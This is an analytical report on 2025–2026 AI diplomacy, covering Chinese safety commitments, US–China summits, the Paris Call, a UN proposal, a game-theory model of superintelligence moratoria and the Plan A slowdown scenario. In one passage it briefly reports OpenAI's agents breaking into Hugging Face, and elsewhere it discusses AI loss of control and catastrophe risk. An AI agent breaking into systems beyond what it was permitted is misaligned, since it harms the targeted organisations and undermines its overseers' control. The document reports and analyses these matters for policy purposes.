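Chinese developers have adopted Western safety commitments more readily than Western safety testing. Only one of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments with many of the same provisions, including safety teams and adversarial testing. Yet by 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs in Anthropic's comparison had published any safety evaluations.

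Nationality only partly explains which companies adopt safety norms. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and xAI, also American, were in the D range with the three Chinese companies. The institute has strong views about what counts as safe, but its grades suggest that even in the leading state, some developers had not adopted their neighbours' more careful practices.

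China also regulates AI for its own reasons. Since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act includes a similar duty. Both wanted people to be able to recognise synthetic images, so neither had to persuade the other. Imitation and parallel rule-making work well when a rule mainly helps the state that adopts it, but a limit on automated AI research helps mostly if rivals adopt it too, and that requires an agreement.

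### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China began a new round of AI diplomacy at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators, rather than diplomats and scientists, were mainly coordinating the AI talks. Trade negotiators meet more often and have a steadier channel. This arrangement makes it easier to trade chips for safety measures, but also easier for a tariff dispute to delay both.

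At the Washington summit in September, the two sides made this more definite. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents. It also included a commitment to call AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

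An incident channel could still be valuable. If American agents broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Neither side gives up any capability by having the channel, and each has a reason to use it. But a government that wanted to hide an incident could say nothing.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it. The guardrails may therefore be very weak.

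The pledge on military AI is more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it the next day, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first rule would cover every drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

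These descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement come from American officials, and the May summit gave a reason not to rely on one side's account. Both governments spoke of "strategic stability" afterward, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it, which she calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help two leaders finish a summit on good terms, but engineers would struggle to follow an AI rule written that way.

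Even a clear version of the military pledge would be hard to check. Satellite images can't show whether a person approved an attack. A person might also approve an AI's plan in two seconds without understanding it, which would technically satisfy the rule. Commanders have good reasons of their own to keep people involved, at least while AI makes strange mistakes. But the pledge will be tested if waiting for human approval makes an army slow enough to lose.

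The United States was ahead in AI throughout these talks, but it doesn't seem to have been able to dictate terms. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was already allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Offering American chips gives the United States less leverage if China doesn't want to depend on them.

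Chinese commentators claim that Washington sought an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). The claim is self-serving, but it shows one advantage of talking before anyone has won, when each government could tell its own people that the other side had asked for the talks.

### Paris and the United Nations

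Other states have tried to write rules without waiting for either power. On 9 November 2026 the Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed on the first day, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and the declaration stayed open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

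OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the French initiative, but the US government didn't. China, Google and Meta are also missing from the lists of signatories. So the initiative got signatures from some of the most advanced labs in the leading state without that state's help, but not from China, its main rival.

The text goes further than the usual summit declaration in a few places. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use before release, which many laws don't cover. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise whistleblowers a safe channel.

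Elsewhere the declaration's wording is loose. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signers will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports "would help". They promise strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that competent national authorities establish or recognise. A developer whose government sets weak standards could honour that promise without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

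Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN includes nearly every state, so its framework could have the broad consent that a winner's rules would lack. But a year is short, since the final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took nearly three years to negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves most of the work to his successor. The United States and China can also veto any Security Council attempt to enforce a framework against them.

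| Initiative | Main content | Binding? | Can others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | Dialogue and incident channel | No | They can see whether calls come, but not what a government leaves out |
| Shenzhen summit, November | Undefined guardrails; humans involved in military decisions | No | No |
| Paris Call, November | Evaluation, incident sharing, shutdown mechanisms | No | Partly, if developers publish results |
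| UN proposal, November | Global framework with oversight | Nothing agreed yet | Depends on the oversight |

None of these initiatives would stop a state from developing an AI it wanted. Rivals can accept them while they race because they give up little by doing so, and some of the initiatives will prevent accidents. To slow the race, the leading states would have to accept a limit that held back their own AI development.

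### When would both states prefer to pause?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when two self-interested states would each accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which is assumed to remove the danger. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI and causing a catastrophe for both. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

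A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. After a safe win, the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. A catastrophe scores −C, and C can be greater than 1 because human extinction could be much worse than winning is good.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage strongly affects who wins (technological uncertainty is 0.1 in the model). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If only one pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because a racer that wins has an 85% chance of safety and a 15% chance of losing C.

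If C is 1, racing is worth 0.57, so a state does better to break the pause. If C is 2, racing is worth only 0.45 and the pause can hold. The break-even point is about 1.6. More generally, a state will keep a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − p/q) − 1,

where p is its chance of winning if both pause and q is its chance if it races alone. The formula makes two useful points. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to keep, and so does anything that reduces what a cheat would gain by moving first.

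States may never begin a pause, even if it could hold once begun. With C at 2, mutual racing is worth about 0.13 to each state, while pausing alone is worth −0.06, so a state that expects its rival to race should race too. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. A state should pause regardless of what its rival does only if C is above about 8.9.

The next table uses the formulas from Roussel and colleagues to show how a lead changes this. The middle columns show how high C must be for each state to keep a mutual pause.

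| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader keeps the pause above | Follower keeps the pause above | Result if C = 2 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | Both race | 15% |
| 88% | 0 | 3.6 | Leader pauses, follower races | 6% |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The follower in the bottom row has only a 12% chance of winning under a mutual pause, but it can raise this to 38% by racing while the leader is careful. It therefore needs to fear a catastrophe much more before it will hold back. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

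In the model, a mutual moratorium is easiest to sustain between equals, which counts against Anthropic's hope that talks will go best when the United States is far ahead. But a commanding lead allows the leader to pause alone, and the 6% risk in the bottom row is well below the 15% risk of an all-out race. A moderate lead is the most dangerous position, because the follower won't accept it and the leader isn't far enough ahead to be careful.

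The model leaves out a great deal. Each state chooses once, without seeing what the other does, so there are no inspections and no chance to respond to cheating. The race ends when one state wins, although in reality the loser might still build an unsafe superintelligence later. Roussel and colleagues also mention that presidents care about elections, and that more than two states may eventually be able to compete. Their assumption that a pause removes all danger is optimistic, since Lifland thinks even several years of safety work might not be enough.

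The result also depends on the 15% chance that a racing state loses control. If that chance were only 5%, evenly matched states would need a C of about 2.9 to keep the pause. Governments that disagree about the danger could look at the same model and choose differently.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the new government safety institutes and an American poll in which 61% thought AI threatened humanity. This evidence is mixed. The poll measures public worry, and a government can keep racing for years while its public is worried. Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, on his first day back in office.

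### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario running to 2040 that shows what an agreement requiring sacrifices might look like in practice. The group's forecasters don't expect it to happen. The scenario describes what the United States could achieve if it made good choices while every other country behaved realistically. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the central idea as a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

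Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of it, explains the steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They locate nearly all the existing ones.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, at the same speed.
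5. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, private companies would still train and sell AI, and there would be no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that the monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

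China would have two reasons to agree. Its leaders may share the fear of losing control, and China is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Plan A is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's bargain. The United States would still propose the rules, but it would give up its lead to get China's agreement instead of using that lead to enforce them.

Other countries would join as observers with little say, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Even in an ideal scenario, most of the world would follow rules that two states wrote.

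The AI Futures Project doesn't trust either country to be honest. It expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that a cheat uses the rest. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This looks rather optimistic, because 1.5% of today's advanced chips is about 300,000 on Epoch's count. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could carry out nine training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more chips to remain unaccounted for, about a million, which is closer to 5%.

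A small laboratory might also find a way to build superintelligence with few chips. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks the plan largely discounts this risk, but finds that reasonable because about 90% of algorithmic progress seems to depend on large amounts of compute. The remaining 10% could still be a serious problem over a decade.

Plan A aims to finish the safety work before the agreement collapses. To show that such agreements may not last, Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in 2026. Plan A's creators put the chance that something like the plan happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

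### Breakout and dry tinder

Aschenbrenner would expect such a deal to fail much sooner. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a government that understands superintelligence well enough to fear it will also understand what it could gain by getting there first, so each side would be tempted to break the deal. He adds that countries have struggled to keep climate agreements, which he considers a much easier problem.

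This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that fear alone will produce a treaty. In terms of the moratorium model, he is claiming that W and C rise together. But W can't go above 1, because a winner can't take more than everything at stake, while C has no upper limit. If both governments saw a race as a serious threat to human survival, fear could eventually outweigh the temptation. His objection is strongest when leaders are sure that superintelligence means victory but only fairly worried that it means disaster, which may be roughly what many officials believe now.

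An agreement can also make breakout, where a state overtakes its rival in secret, take longer. A state that would need two years has much less reason to try than one that would need two months. Inspections, registered chips and shared research all slow breakout, but some other features of Plan A would speed it up.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the longer the Plan A deal lasts before collapsing, the faster the intelligence explosion that follows would be. The deal holds back AI software while the world keeps building data centres, so total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast)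 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the governments would ban the dangerous ones. This would also leave a stock of published but unused methods, and a country that cheated could simply start using them all. As more countries built large data centres, more of them could do this, and each would have a reason to act before another did.

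Plan A proposes that the United States and China enforce an agreement by threatening each other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

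Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out this punishment. The victim would have to detect the cheating and strike almost at once. A delay of even a few days could let the cheat finish its intelligence explosion, copy its new AI elsewhere or send troops to guard the site. Striking would also invite the other side to destroy the victim's own data centres, and much of its economy with them. The fear of retaliation that keeps both sides from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here keep the victim from delivering the punishment the agreement depends on.

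Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI could order the strike without human approval, which would make the threat more believable. But this would break the rule Bessent described in November, since bombing another country's data centres is a major military operation. A norm that keeps people in charge of military AI could therefore make it harder to enforce a much more important norm.

A failed deal could also leave the United States worse off than no deal. In the AI Futures Project's figures, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the agreement and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares would be 35% and 20%, which would cut the American lead from tenfold to less than twofold. China would also have all the published algorithms. Forethought thinks it would be "pretty dire" if China's ruler gained a decisive advantage from this.

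Forethought nevertheless sympathises with Plan A, because it thinks AI progress will have to slow down at some point. How much the dry tinder matters depends on how dangerous an uncontrolled race would be. If the race would almost certainly end in disaster, the risk of a faster disaster after a failed treaty is little reason to avoid trying one. If the race carried only a 10% risk of disaster, perhaps because a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, a failed treaty could make things much worse.

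It would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. That leaves less for a cheat to exploit, and governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. The disadvantages are that better software may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read, and that stolen software is easier to hide than stolen chips.

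The nearest precedent for norms spreading without a dominant state is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles and missile defences. They were roughly equal by then, and each could count the other's launchers from space. The agreement shows that rivals can accept a demanding limit when neither is dominant, but they kept the weapons they already had, and neither thought that a few months of secret work could give one side a decisive advantage. The AI rules that have spread so far involve reporting, testing and dialogue. No AI limit has yet been signed that China or the United States would badly want to break, so Aschenbrenner's prediction that one of them would break out is untested.
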